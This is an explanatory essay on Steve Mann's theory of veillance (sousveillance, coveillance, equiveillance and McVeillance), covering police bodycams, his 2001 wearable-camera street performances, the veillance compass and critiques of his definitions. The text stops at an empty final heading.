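# Steve Mann's theory of veillance: undersight, coveillance, equiveillance and metaveillance

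## Surveillance as oversight and sousveillance as undersight

Sousveillance is watching from below, as when a shopper photographs a shopkeeper or a passer-by films a police officer. Steve Mann, an electrical engineer at the University of Toronto, coined the word as a counterpart to surveillance, or watching from above. He has since added terms for people watching each other (coveillance), a balance between watching from above and below (equiveillance), and the sensing of sensors (metaveillance).

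Mann came to the subject by wearing computers, which he began doing as a teenager in the 1970s. He helped to found the wearable computing group at MIT, took his doctorate there in 1997, and has worn camera eyeglasses of his own design for much of his life. Philipupillai (2014), in *Mann argues for right to sousveillance in MIT Technology Review editorial*, notes his reputation as the "father of wearable computing". Mann (2004), in *Sousveillance*, recalled that ordinary people slowly got used to his equipment while guards and officials grew more hostile, especially in places with the most surveillance cameras. Much of the theory grows out of this personal impression.

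The other starting point is the panopticon, the English reformer Jeremy Bentham's plan for prisons, schools, hospitals and workplaces in which the people inside could never tell whether anyone was watching them. The French philosopher Michel Foucault later used it as a model of modern power, since people who might be watched at any moment begin to police themselves. In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) proposed an "inverse panopticon" that would give individuals the same surveillance tools and let them observe those in authority.

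### The words

The French verb *veiller* means to watch. *Sur* means over and *sous* means under, so surveillance is watching from above and sousveillance is watching from below. In *The Sightfield* (2014), Mann uses *veillance*, without a prefix, for watching or sensing of any kind, with no assumption about who holds power. Veillance does not require cameras. Police who listen in on a phone call are practising surveillance, and so is a machine-learning algorithm that senses a person, according to Mann's *Surveillance (oversight), Sousveillance (undersight), and Metaveillance (seeing sight itself)* (2016).

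The nearest English word to surveillance is *oversight*, which can mean either supervision or a careless mistake. Mann (2017), in *Veillance*, suggests that this double meaning may be why English speakers say "surveillance cameras" and not "oversight cameras". Mann (2012), in *McVeillance*, had already used the double meaning in a slogan: "A society with oversight-only is an oversight on our part." He calls the missing half *undersight*.

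The glossary of the 2004 paper used "undersight" to explain sousveillance. The term reached a wider audience in 2009, when Mann wrote about "Citizen 'Undersight'" for *h+ Magazine*. O'Flynn (2011), in *Love this. Steven Mann, the Blair Watch Project & Sousveillance*, reposted the article's opening, which concerns Robert Dziekanski, a man newly arrived from Poland whom police tasered at Vancouver airport in October 2007. A witness named Paul Pritchard recorded the killing, and his recording, not the surveillance cameras, helped bring it to light. Mann and Ferenbok (2013), in *New Media and the power politics of sousveillance in a surveillance-dominated world*, gave undersight a more openly political role, arguing that so many people now carried cameras that watching from below could check the corruption to which a society with only oversight is prone. By 2016 the word was in the title of Mann's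 computer-vision paper, though its definition had kept changing over these years.

### Where to draw the line

Mann's definitions classify typical cases the same way, although they rely on different features of those cases. A store's ceiling camera pointed at shoppers is surveillance, and a shopper's phone pointed back at the manager is sousveillance.

In 2003, Mann and colleagues used authority to distinguish surveillance, in which organizations observe people, from sousveillance, in which people observe those in authority. Their best-known example of sousveillance was George Holliday's videotape of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, but they also gave more ordinary ones, such as taxi passengers photographing their drivers. Ali and Mann kept this test in *The inevitability of the transition from a surveillance-society to a veillance-society* (2013) and defined authority as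 both the ability and the legitimacy to impose one's will on another. John Danaher objected to including legitimacy in a 2014 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In many of the worst cases of surveillance, the watcher has power without any right to it, and if authority includes a moral right to enforce one's will, the definition settles much of the ethical argument in advance. He proposed dropping legitimacy from the definition, which improves the test.

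The 2004 paper added participation to the distinction. It defined surveillance as recording by a higher-ranking person who takes no part in the activity, while sousveillance includes any recording by a participant. Mann compared this with phone calls, which in most American states a party to the call may record and an outsider may not. The comparison gives the test some moral appeal, since a party to a conversation has heard it anyway. But the test fits Mann's own examples badly. Holliday took no part in the traffic stop and Pritchard was a witness, so they count as participants only if everyone within sight does. The 2004 glossary avoids the problem by listing a second sense, in which a person of lower authority records a high-ranking official. DATA-PSST's *In a Veillance Society, can we resist dataveillance of our selves?* (2014), a post on the blog of an academic seminar series, likewise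 accepts either test, defining surveillance as watching by those with power *or* by non-participants. On that wording, watching by a powerful participant counts as both surveillance and sousveillance.

By 2014 Mann was classifying cameras by where they were mounted. In *The Sightfield*, surveillance means cameras on fixed objects such as land and buildings, and sousveillance means cameras on people. Anyone can apply this test by looking, which probably appeals to Mann as an engineer who wants to measure veillance, but the test ignores rank. A prison guard in camera glasses would be doing sousveillance, and a tenant with a camera over her own front door would be doing surveillance. Mann had been more permissive in *Eye Am a Camera*, a 2012 article for *TIME*, where watching could be "from below" either physically or hierarchically, and cameras on cars and wheelchairs were a middle ground.

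Mann also cares about who can forbid others to record. He defines McVeillance as using surveillance cameras while prohibiting other people from using their own. The definition applies to a place or a policy, not to a single camera. A shop with twenty ceiling cameras that lets its customers film is practicing surveillance but not McVeillance. Although the ban is part of Mann's definition of McVeillance only, much of his criticism of surveillance is an objection to such bans.

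The 2016 paper has a simpler formula, in which surveillance is when "we're being watched" and sousveillance is when "we do the watching". MESH Cities' *Sousveillant Cities and Media* gives a variant, "Big Watching" and "Little Watching". The 2016 formula is a weak definition because it depends on who "we" are, so a police chief could use it to call police monitoring of the public sousveillance.

### The police body camera

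These tests give different answers for a camera on a police officer's chest. The officer has authority over the people in the frame, so by the 2003 test it is surveillance. The officer is also a party to the arrest and the camera sits on a person, so by the tests of 2004 and 2014 it is sousveillance. Whether there is McVeillance depends on whether the officer lets bystanders film back. Other writers have not settled the matter either. The Baffler's *Watching the Watchers* lists "body cams" next to phone cameras as surveillance from underneath.

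*Police Bodycams as Equiveillance Tools?* (Houwing and Ritsema van Eck, 2020) points out that American advocates promoted bodycams as protection for civilians against police violence, whereas the Dutch police introduced them largely to record and discipline civilians. The Dutch police were responding to violence against officers and to the spread of phone videos, including footage of the arrest in which Mitch Henriquez died and of a thirteen-year-old whom an officer handcuffed to a police motorcycle and made to jog to the station. The police said that such clips leave out the officer's point of view and whatever provoked the officer's actions. They claimed that bodycams would create an "equal playing field", or what Mann would call equiveillance, because the cameras would cover a longer stretch of time and citizens would have a right to see the footage.

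Houwing and Ritsema van Eck reject the claim on three grounds, one of which is viewpoint. A chest camera shows the citizen's face but not the officer's, films people slightly from below so that they loom, and shakes whenever the officer moves. Their example is the police shooting of Alton Sterling in the United States in 2016. The bodycam footage is jerky and full of shouting and heavy breathing, which suggests a frantic struggle. A security camera on a wall also recorded the event. They read its footage as clearly showing that Sterling was not aggressive and that the bodycam images shook because the officers were attacking him.

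Their second reason is control over recording. In 2020 no Dutch rule specified when a bodycam had to be on, and wearing one was voluntary, so an officer could insult someone first and then film only the reaction. The third is access to the footage. Citizens had a legal right to it, but they often could not tell whether any existed, the procedure for requesting it was obscure, and the police decided which recordings to keep beyond the standard four weeks.

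Sander Flight's 2019 evaluation of the Amsterdam pilot gave mixed support to the police case for body cameras. Violence fell where officers wore them, and the officers felt safer. Flight could not say whether citizens had become calmer or officers more professional. No recording served as evidence in a criminal case.

Houwing and Ritsema van Eck seem right about the Dutch cameras, and their reasons count against sorting cameras by where they sit. In the Sterling case the fixed camera helped the man on the ground and the worn one flattered the police. What mattered was who could start the recording, aim it and keep the file. Mann came close to this in 2004, when he listed the "locus of control" as one contrast among many: with the authorities under surveillance, more often with the individual under sousveillance. If control is decisive, a police bodycam is surveillance that happens to be wearable.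 The remedies that Houwing and Ritsema van Eck propose fit this reading, since two of the three are fixed rules for when the camera runs and equal access for citizens. (The other is a rule about where on the body it goes.)

### Hypocrisy and integrity

In December 2014 Mann (2014), in *Seminar 1*, a position statement for the DATA-PSST seminars, attached a set of values to the two words:

| Surveillance (oversight) | Sousveillance (undersight) |
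|---|---|
| Hypocrisy | Integrity |
| Secrecy | Openness |
| Centralized | Distributed |

Mann argues that people who watch others while forbidding them to watch back have a conflict of interest, which tends to invite corruption. He cites the case of Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police shot dead in 2005 after mistaking him for someone else. By Mann's account, the police seized four surveillance recordings and then claimed that all were blank, although transit officials had already viewed them.

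Of the terms paired with surveillance, "centralized" comes closest to following from the definitions. If surveillance is watching by authorities, and authorities are few, then few parties will tend to hold the recordings. But the link fails if surveillance means cameras on property, because a street of private doorbell cameras has many owners. Sousveillance can also become centralized, when thousands of people store their videos with one company. Mann sees this danger, and *Veillance* asks whether centralized data collection will turn sousveillance into another corruptible authority.

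Mann has some evidence that surveillance is secretive. Manufacturers hide cameras in streetlights and behind smoked plastic domes, and when he opened a microwave motion sensor, he found that someone had ground the numbers off all the chips. But much surveillance is done openly. Danaher mentions signs on his train that remind passengers of the cameras, and Mann himself remarks that the operators of domed cameras want people to know they are being watched and conceal only the direction of the lens. Sousveillance is not always open either. Mann has built eyeglasses that conceal their camera, and some of his 2001 street performances involved covert recording. The 2004 paper allows for these exceptions by describing surveillance recordings as "usually" secret and sousveillance recordings as "often" public, but the 2014 table drops both qualifiers.

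Surveillance is hypocritical only when those who watch forbid the people they watch to do the same, which is McVeillance. Mann says only that practitioners of surveillance "often" prohibit sousveillance, and someone would have to count how often they do. His claim about "integrity" has even less support. He reasons that because integrity is the opposite of hypocrisy and sousveillance is the opposite of surveillance, sousveillance must have integrity. This does not follow, since a citizen who films an officer can also delete the half of the clip that makes the citizen look bad. If Mann is right about the de Menezes case, it shows the danger of leaving the only recording with the people it might incriminate, and that danger is the same for surveillance and sousveillance.

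Danaher complained that Mann's papers are full of excursions into etymology that give no real insight into the phenomena and are "somewhat of a distraction". This is a little harsh on *veillance*, a useful neutral word that English lacked, but the complaint could go further on *sur* and *sous*. "Above" can mean higher up a wall or higher in rank, and the French prefixes make these sound like one property. This is a large part of why Mann's tests give conflicting answers about the body camera.

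### The lesser terms

A diagram in the 2016 paper adds several terms to the main ones, and Mann's text and earlier glossary supply others. Kineveillance is probably the most useful of these because it covers both an officer's bodycam and a bystander's phone, without specifying whether the person recording ranks above or below the person recorded.

| Term | Mann's definition |
|---|---|
| Kineveillance | Sensing from a moving frame of reference, as with wearable cameras and drones |
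| Malveillance | Harmful surveillance |
| Bienveillance | Beneficial surveillance, as when a sensor turns on a light for someone |
| Perveillance | Pervasive surveillance, typically by computers built into the surroundings (2004) |
| Autoveillance, dataveillance, stativeillance | In the diagram, with no definition |

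## Coveillance: people watching each other

Two friends who photograph each other at dinner are practicing *coveillance*, which differs from surveillance and sousveillance because neither friend ranks above the other. Mann, Nolan and Wellman named it in 2003 and defined it as side-to-side observation in which peers can see both the recording and the resulting images. The online dictionary Word Spy lists their paper as the earliest use of the word.

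They counted coveillance as neither surveillance nor sousveillance because both of those involve an authority, as watcher or watched. That reason depends only on rank, not on whether people can see the camera. They soon relax the visibility requirement, describing people filmed by a concealed camera as "being coveilled". Equal rank therefore seems to define coveillance, and the visibility condition reads more like a guess about when peers will tolerate being filmed.

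### The five performances

In 2001 Mann and his students took wearable cameras into the streets, malls, shops and restaurants of a large English-Canadian city. They borrowed their method from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who exposed unspoken social rules by breaking them. The authors had five expectations:

- Ordinary people will generally not object to other ordinary people recording them if they can see the camera and the picture.
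- They will generally not object to a hidden camera either, if the wearer also displays its pictures.
- Organizations that practice surveillance will generally object to obvious sousveillance on their premises.
- Their staff will object more to the challenge to their authority than to the recording.
- Staff will often relent if the recording looks like one large corporation monitoring another, which the authors call "high-level coveillance".

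In the first performance, the wearer walked through busy evening crowds with a data projector and a backpack full of batteries. The projector threw live video of passers-by onto the ground, captioned with the web address www.existech.com. Many people took it for advertising and asked "what are you selling today?" Shoppers and young people queuing for dance clubs liked product displays and disliked artistic or satirical ones. Few people minded appearing in an advertisement.

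This looks like support for the first expectation. But according to the paper, when the wearer seemed to have official backing, the performance was arguably surveillance rather than coveillance, and passers-by became more tolerant. So some of the warmest reactions came from people who did not think they were dealing with a peer.

The second performance replaced the visible camera with a concealed infrared one and mixed its pictures with slogans such as "ADVERTISING IS THEFT of personal solitude". People looked for the camera and often seemed amused. The mood changed in malls and stores, where a confrontation with security staff became more likely whether the display showed satire or advertising.

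For the third, the wearer added a head-mounted consumer camera to make the recording unmistakable. Every 19 seconds it flashed and clicked loudly, and the new photograph appeared on the ground beside the live video. The text now read "CAMERAS REDUCE CRIME". Mall and store staff often objected.

The fourth performance began when performers with hidden cameras asked shop staff about the dark domes on their ceilings. One employee said the domes were temperature sensors, and a record store owner said they were light fixtures. The performers then played these recordings back to the staff on flat-panel displays. They also wore similar domes, sometimes without knowing whether there was a camera inside.

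In the fifth performance, the domes became fashion accessories with a glossy corporate brochure, so an employee who objected to them would be objecting to a consumer product. In one version, people entered a shop wearing larger and larger domes until someone complained. In another, staff objected to the screens that performers were wearing, and the performers offered to cover the screens with paper, which would have left the cameras uncovered. The article uses this example to distinguish privacy, which a camera invades by collecting information, from solitude, which a screen invades by intruding on people nearby. It does not report how often the offer satisfied anyone, which would have helped to show whether the loss of privacy or of solitude bothered the staff.

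### Will not, may not, cannot

Staff reacted more to the wearer's excuse than to the camera. The less choice the wearer appeared to have, the less the staff objected.

| The wearer... | For example | Typical reaction of staff |
|---|---|---|
| *will not* stop recording | Refuses when asked | The confrontation escalates |
| *may not* stop recording | Has a contract that requires the pictures | The situation stays neutral |
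| *cannot* stop recording | Has a camera stuck in the "on" position, or eyeglasses screwed to a frame on the skull | The recording usually becomes acceptable |

In one variant, the wearer spoke loudly into a headset to a remote "boss", saying that people seemed to object to being photographed. According to Mann and colleagues, the hostility then disappeared. They compare this with Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which volunteers followed an experimenter's instructions to give what they believed were electric shocks.

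Mann calls the tactic "self-demotion". In *Existential Technology*, he argues that an individual facing large organizations can become free by being "bound to freedom" by an outside force, and he founded a federally incorporated company as part of this work. The performers found that managers used the same tactic. Some department store managers posed as sales clerks and told the performers to get permission from the manager. Others said head office had ordered the cameras, and head offices in turn pointed to their insurers.

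High-level coveillance applies this to whole organizations. If the wearer's employer requires photographs and the clerk's employer requires ceiling cameras, both are employees following a policy, and the clerk no longer has to defend the shop's authority against a customer. The two can photograph each other, the authors write, and still chat about the weather, sports and working conditions.

This is a plausible account of why objections softened, although the paper is inconsistent about which performance softened them. It says high-level coveillance was expected to work in the fifth, but its conclusion credits the fourth and calls it the only one in which staff accepted the recording. Yet its description of the third says most surveillance personnel did not object once the wearer seemed to have no control.

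The result is also less encouraging for sousveillance than the paper suggests. Staff gave way to what looked like another organization's authority, rather than accepting that a customer may film them. An ordinary shopper who truthfully says "I want a record of this" is still in the "will not" row.

### How much the performances show

Mann and colleagues also claim that objections rose with the number of surveillance cameras present. Casinos, jewelry stores and heavily monitored department stores objected more than department stores with fewer cameras. Mann explained this in his 2004 paper by arguing that the people who point cameras at others are the most afraid of being held accountable.

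Fear of theft is a more ordinary explanation for both the ceiling cameras and the objections, and it would apply even if the staff had nothing to hide. A jeweler has a lot to lose to thieves, and someone filming the counters and exits might be planning a robbery.

Mann's later experience fits neither explanation well. He built cameras into necklaces and told jewelers and pawnbrokers plainly what they contained. By his account, none objected, and many of the jewelers wanted to sell the necklaces. People also wore shirts that might or might not contain a webcam into casinos, including Casino Niagara, without incident, though Mann suspects the guards did not read the shirts. If a fear of being recorded explained the earlier hostility, the necklaces should have provoked it too. Presentation seems to have mattered a great deal, which is closer to the "will not / may not / cannot" finding than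 to the claim about the number of cameras.

The evidence for all of this is thin. Mann and his co-authors say that hundreds of people took part in or watched each performance, but they don't count how many objected and are seldom more precise than "the majority". There was also no control condition. They changed the camera, the message, the setting and the excuse from one performance to the next, often together, so it is hard to know which change produced which reaction. Mann designed the equipment and the performances, took part in them and then co-wrote the report. Another performer, Jennifer Marchand, gave a vivid account, but she had taken a side. She found the experience "refreshing" and described store employees huddling to discuss "strategies of attack".

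A similar outing in 2005 prompted a rival explanation for the objections. Slashdot's *Sousveillance in Seattle* reported that Mann led people from a computing and privacy conference through a downtown mall to photograph its surveillance cameras, which confused the guards. Techdirt's *Sousveillance On Tour* (2005) called the event "staged and silly" and argued that the guards were upset by a large, disruptive group, not by its point. That criticism applies less to a lone wearer in 2001, but a person with an arc-lamp projector and a flashing camera on their head is also disruptive. A better test would send one person with one small camera into many shops and assign the excuse at random.

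The paper raises the question of whether the results would hold outside Canada. A footnote to its remark that citizens "defer to authority" cites Edgar Friedenberg's book on Canadian deference and suggests repeating the performances elsewhere. The Seattle outing suggests that American guards also dislike people photographing their cameras, but it does not settle whether the Canadian public is unusually tolerant of someone who looks official, which is the footnote's concern.

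### How the word changed

Mann changed how he classified coveillance. In 2003 he said that it was not sousveillance, but the glossary of his 2004 paper defines it as "the specific aspect of sousveillance" in which peers monitor each other. The glossary also calls it *côteveillance*, from the French for "side". The 2003 classification is more useful, because sousveillance means watching from below and peers watch each other as equals.

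*Networked* (2012), by Lee Rainie of the Pew Research Center and Wellman, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, applies the term "coveillance" to looking people up on the internet. It cites a 2009 Pew survey in which 69 percent of American internet users had searched for someone online, up from 30 percent in 2001. Thirty-eight percent had looked up friends, 26 percent coworkers or other professional contacts, and 19 percent neighbors or people in their community. Rainie later used the three veillances to organize a Harvard talk about how people handle privacy with government, businesses and each other, announced in Pew Research Center's *Networked Privacy in the Age of Surveillance, Sousveillance, Coveillance* (2015). Mann's 2016 paper also ties "side-to-side watching" to social networking.

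In the 2001 performances, people saw their own picture on the pavement as the camera took it, whereas someone whose neighbor types their name into a search engine usually sees nothing. Being able to see the watching was the main reason given for expecting that people would not mind it. Rainie and Wellman note that Americans may be unhappy about others checking up on them but are quite willing to do it themselves.

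Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses "coveillance" more broadly, to include what Mann calls sousveillance. In a 2014 essay excerpted in Reason's *Tired*, he contrasts a secret, one-way panopticon with a mutual and transparent "coveillance" that "involves watching the watchers".

Some writers also treat coveillance as another name for *personal sousveillance* and credit the 2003 paper with the idea, although the phrase "personal sousveillance" does not appear there. Mann introduced that phrase in 2004 for eye-level recording of one's own experience, as opposed to "hierarchical" sousveillance, which targets people in authority. Reilly's encyclopedia entry *Sousveillance and Social Media* (2020) uses the phrase in Mann's sense.

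Coveillance and personal sousveillance overlap when someone films a dinner with friends, but either can occur without the other. A hiker who records a walk alone is not watching anyone else, and a person who looks up an old classmate is not recording their own experience. Reilly mentions a darker case, the "trophy shots" that American guards took of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. The media scholar Vian Bakir traces these partly to the impulse behind personal sousveillance, but they were not coveillance, because guards and prisoners were not peers.

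Other scholars prefer terms that keep the word surveillance. Andrejevic's *The Work of Watching One Another* uses "lateral surveillance" for peer monitoring through phones, the internet and home investigation kits. Alice Marwick uses "social surveillance", which she distinguishes from the traditional kind partly because it is reciprocal. People who check a friend's Instagram posts know that the friend is checking theirs. Her term also allows for differences in power between formal equals, which the phrase "side-to-side" tends to hide.

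### The nosy neighbor

One worry about coveillance is that it encourages people to pry into each other's lives. A neighbor with a camera can record who comes and goes, draw conclusions and pass them on without answering to anyone. Mann partly accepted this in 2004, writing that sousveillance tends to make a large city work more like a small town, with "the pitfalls of gossip" as well as a sense of community.

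Defenders of peer watching reply that it makes communities more self-reliant, because residents who keep their own record of what happens on their street can solve crimes together and depend less on someone watching from above. Mann, Nolan and Wellman argue that traditional neighborhood watch no longer suits most cities because houses stand empty during the day, friends live far apart and shopkeepers do not know their customers. People who have lost the protection of a village will look for a substitute, which explains the demand for coveillance but does not establish whether it protects anyone.

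Some of the stories in *Networked* suggest that peer watching can protect people. Karyl Chastain Beal, who ran a memorial website for people who had died by suicide, noticed that a woman had submitted her own name. Beal found out where she lived and called the police, who reached her before she took an overdose. Beal also traced a woman in Canada, and the police got her to a hospital in time. Peer watching helped save lives in both cases, but Beal relied on the police, so the cases only weakly support the idea that communities can manage without an authority. Other people in the same survey had used similar searches to discover that their doctor was transsexual, or that a sister's former boyfriend went to events where people dress as animals, with no obvious benefit to any community.

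Mann also argues in defense of sousveillance that its privacy violations tend to correct themselves, because they are usually obvious and the person filmed can talk to the person behind the camera. This is reasonable for a conspicuous camera, such as a flashing one worn on the head, but it fails for online searches because the person being looked up seldom knows about the search.

Kelly thinks people could get used to mutual watching because they have lived with it before. In a passage reproduced in Hot Air's *Why you should embrace surveillance not fight it* (2014), he argues that humans lived for eons in tribes without secrets, and that constant mutual monitoring "can feel comfortable" if it is truly equal. But he also observes in *The Technium* (2014) that people leave the countryside for cities because cities offer more choices, and that very few go back. Those choices presumably include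 getting away from watchful neighbors.

His condition of equality is also hard to meet. *TikTok, Do Your Thing* (2025), a study of reactions to TikTok users who identify strangers, describes the practice as social surveillance among peers, but an unequal form of it. The creator watches the subject, and other users then watch the subject too while talking to the creator. All of them may be ordinary citizens, but the stranger in the video has no comparable view of the people watching.

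## Equiveillance: the balance between watching from above and from below

Coveillance is watching among equals. Mann proposed *equiveillance* for people who are not equals, such as a shopkeeper and a shopper. The shopkeeper can keep the ceiling camera, and the shopper may film too. In 2012 Mann called surveillance "for the most part unstoppable" and pointed out that a person can favor both surveillance and watching from below.

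In his 2004 paper, Mann defined equiveillance as the "equilibrium (balance)" between surveillance and sousveillance. The paper's "Equiveillance Table" contrasts the two (secret recordings and public ones, cameras on buildings and cameras on people) but doesn't show how to tell when they balance.

Mann and Ferenbok set a higher standard in 2013. Bakir (2015), in *Veillant Panoptic Assemblage*, quotes their description of a society with extensive watching where "the power requirements to enact change from below are marginal". Ordinary people in such a society can see what the authorities do and change it without much difficulty. A town could give every resident a camera and still fail to meet this standard if the council ignored the videos. Mann and Ferenbok expected a society that met it to protect whistle-blowers, encourage public debate, and take up participatory projects and changes to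 the system.

### The veillance compass

Mann's "veillance compass" puts surveillance on one axis and sousveillance on another at right angles to it, so that a society can have more or less of each independently. Its corners are four kinds of society. People who argue about surveillance often picture a single line from privacy to security, but Mann objected in 2012 that this line has no place for a citizen who photographs a police officer.

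| Society | Surveillance | Sousveillance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equiveillance | Accepts | Accepts | Authorities watch citizens, who watch back with smartphones |
| McVeillance | Accepts | Resists | A Dublin development authority tries to stop people photographing the streets it controls |
| Univeillance | Resists | Accepts | People share recordings through encrypted messages that the state cannot read |
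| Counterveillance | Resists | Resists | A clutch bag spoils paparazzi photographs by repelling the flash |

This two-by-two version follows Danaher's blog post, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Sousveillance and Surveillance* (2014), with further examples from Bakir and DATA-PSST.

The label for the third society has changed. In 2012 Mann called it "Anti-McVeillance" and gave the example of someone who wears a camera into McDonald's while vandalizing the restaurant's own cameras. Bakir cites a 2013 paper by Mann for the current definitions, in which univeillance blocks surveillance but leaves sousveillance possible, and counterveillance blocks both.

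Danaher did not understand why it was called "univeillance", since a society with only surveillance also has just one veillance. DATA-PSST's gloss, "one-party consent", probably explains the name. This is the legal term for the phone-recording rule that Mann borrowed in 2004. But DATA-PSST then describes univeillance as one person filming another without consent, which is a looser idea because it does not specify whether anyone has blocked the cameras on the ceiling.

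Mann also tried to put numbers on the compass. He defined McVeillance, *M*, as the ratio of surveillance cameras, *S*, to sousveillance cameras, *s*:

*M* = *S* / *s*

A restaurant with eight surveillance cameras and two customers with cameras has an *M* of 4, and a balanced restaurant would presumably have an *M* of 1. The abstract of *New Media and the power politics of sousveillance in a surveillance-dominated world* still describes McVeillance as this ratio.

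The ratio is a poor measure of balance. It ignores whether the restaurant bans customers' cameras, which is the heart of Mann's verbal definition. It also treats all cameras as equal. If forty diners have phones in their pockets, *M* falls to 0.2, as though the customers dominated the restaurant. DATA-PSST asks how many sousveillant cameras equal one surveillant camera, and counting cannot answer that. (Mann later proposed measuring what cameras can see, which he calls veillance flux.)

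The 2012 essay gives a second formula, in which McVeillance is surveillance *minus* sousveillance. Mann notes that this agrees with the ratio if the axes are logarithmic, since log *M* = log *S* − log *s*. But he also wants the axes to include negative numbers of cameras, reasoning that a restaurant that destroys a customer's camera "owes" one. A logarithmic axis cannot show these, because its zero stands for one camera and the values below zero stand for fractions of a camera.

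Danaher prefers equiveillance partly because he rejects the alternatives. He suspects that nobody wants McVeillance, since even the businesses that impose it would not tolerate it themselves. Univeillance seems impossible to him because some authority will always try to monitor people, and he doubts that technology could deliver counterveillance unless everyone walked around in a metal cage that blocks radio waves. These objections rule out only the extremes, since a country could keep some surveillance and still require warrants, limit how long the police store footage, or ban cameras from locker rooms. The compass can represent such a country, although its four labels emphasize the extremes.

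### McDonald's and the right to record

The "Mc" in McVeillance comes partly from "McDonaldization", the sociologist George Ritzer's term for the spread of fast-food principles through society, and partly from Mann's visit to a McDonald's. By Mann's account, three employees physically assaulted him there on July 1, 2012, because he was wearing his "Digital Eye Glass", a computerized seeing aid with a camera. Platform.coop's *Mcveillance, Coveillance, and Socioveillance in the Context of Social Business* places the incident in Paris, where he was eating with his family. McDonald's said later that month that the staff it interviewed had described a polite exchange with no physical altercation.

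Mann responded by proposing the Mann-Wassell Law, which would have let people record their personal space for self-protection in any public place, including restaurants that forbid recording. Philipupillai reports that he "co-sponsored" the law in the New York State Assembly, but only Assembly members can sponsor bills there, so he probably helped to draft it. Mann also argued that a surveillance recording resembles a contract, and that a court should refuse to admit it as evidence if one party keeps a copy and forbids the other to have one.

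That penalty could hurt the wrong person. Suppose a shop bans customers' cameras and its own camera then records one customer robbing another. Excluding the footage would punish the victim for the shop's policy and help the robber. Fining the shop would make more sense.

New York later adopted a narrower right. In 2020 Assemblymember Perry argued for a right-to-record bill on the ground that "everyone has a camera in their pockets", according to the New York State Assembly. The statute, New York State Senate's *79 P*, covers police officers and security guards, but only when they are enforcing the law under state authority. It protects someone who films an arrest, but it would probably not have helped Mann in a dispute with restaurant staff over the kind of house rule he means by McVeillance.

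### Evidence of one's own

The simplest argument for balance is that people need evidence that nobody else controls. In 2004 Mann compared his wearable recorder to the "black box" in an aircraft and explained that it sent data to remote storage so that an attacker could not destroy the data. Mann says that guards at the Art Gallery of Ontario pushed him out of the building because they feared cameras. In response, his lab began to equip every seeing aid with a way to save a recording of what had just happened.

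Mann's 2012 essay gives a more serious case. A security guard at an Edinburgh visitor attraction used its cameras to stalk a cleaner, made lewd comments to her over the radio, and sexually assaulted her. She said there had been footage that could have proved the assault, but it had gone missing. The guard was still fined and placed on the sex offenders register for three years, but a recording made by the cleaner herself would have been valuable because her employer could not have lost it.

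This argument convincingly supports a right to record, but that right is less than a balance of power. Ali and Mann claim that documentary evidence would also make people less helpless when dealing with bureaucracies. Danaher replies, in his second IEET essay, that an official's rules may be complex, vague or discretionary, and a perfect record of a citizen's actions is of little use against a rule that lets the official decide either way.

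### Half-truths and ladders

In 2016 Mann called surveillance "a half-truth without sousveillance" and argued that several viewpoints from several parties bring people closer to what happened. The shooting of Alton Sterling supports the argument for several viewpoints. Bystanders filmed it on their phones and a wall-mounted security camera also recorded it, so a useful second view can come from below or from above, as long as it comes from someone other than the officers.

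The 2012 essay adds a theory of how one-sided watching corrupts. If a city puts cameras only on its east side, some crime will move west. If it puts cameras on every street, Mann argues, crime will move up the social hierarchy, to the police officers and shopkeepers who do the watching. As street thieves go to jail, stolen goods become scarce and their price rises, which makes theft more tempting to people higher up. An oversight committee to watch the police would only push corruption up another level. Mann's solution is for people at the bottom to watch every level.

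He concedes that "surveillance causes corruption" would be an oversimplification, and he leaves the size of the effect to future research. The price mechanism is the weakest part of the argument. It might apply to a guard who steals phones, but a shortage of stolen phones gives a police chief no reason to take bribes or cover up a beating. And if watching mainly displaces crime, then sousveillance should displace it too, perhaps into offices where citizens can't bring cameras. The argument would be stronger if he dropped the ladder and claimed only that some people who control the only recording will use it selectively.

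### Trust, trade and good behavior

In their 2013 paper, Ali and Mann argue that societies that reject sousveillance will end up poorer than those that accept it, and that its spread is therefore inevitable in the long run.

Danaher's first IEET essay reconstructs the economic argument with a story from the philosopher David Hume. Two farmers have corn that ripens at different times, and each needs the other's help to bring in the harvest. Whoever gets help first has no reason to return it, so neither helps and both lose part of their crop to rot. If each could use sousveillance to record the other's promise and later prove it to a court or to the neighbors, they could cooperate safely without having to trust each other.

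It could also fix markets where one side knows more than the other. A careful driver could show an insurer years of records, and the seller of a used car could prove how gently he had treated it. A house painter could let clients watch him follow their instructions. If something happens that a contract does not cover, recordings of the negotiation might settle what the parties meant.

Danaher objects that detailed records don't always settle disagreements. Lawyers often have meticulous records of how a constitution was written and still disagree about what it means. He also objects that some people treat trust as part of the deal. An executive negotiating a merger, for example, might ask the other side to switch off their recorders as a gesture of good faith. Ali and Mann expect such cases to be rare because people will get used to the cameras, as they got used to surveillance cameras on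 trains. Danaher answers that people had no choice about the cameras on trains. A voluntary exchange needs consent, and if enough people dislike being recorded, the technology may never become common enough for them to get used to it.

His best objection is about bargaining power. Once careful drivers volunteer their records, an insurer can demand records from everyone, and customers who are legally obliged to buy insurance cannot refuse. Employers can do the same to workers. The customer wears the camera, but the company requires it to be on and decides the consequences of what it records, so this is surveillance by the authority test. It is hard to see how Ali and Mann could answer without adding legal limits on who may demand a recording, and those limits would then achieve much of what they expect sousveillance to achieve.

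Their prediction has come half true, since phone cameras are everywhere but camera glasses have been less successful. Google developed Glass, a wearable device with a camera and a small display, in 2013. Guadamuz (2026) describes it as having "long lived in infamy" in *Smart glasses, augmented reality, and always-on surveillance*. The title is telling because it applies "surveillance" to a camera that an ordinary person wears.

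Some also hope that people behave better when others can see them. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* reviews studies that compared how often hospital staff cleaned their hands under open and secret observation. Open observation raised compliance by 7 to 16 percentage points in studies before 2009 and by 30 to 34 in later ones. Another study recorded 21 hand-cleaning events an hour when staff were observed and 8 when they were not.

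These effects are large, but they come from official observation, which is closer to surveillance. A patient with a phone has less influence over a nurse's career than an auditor does. The comparison also suggests that sousveillance would have to be conspicuous to improve behavior, because staff who do not know they are being watched have no reason to change.

### The light switch

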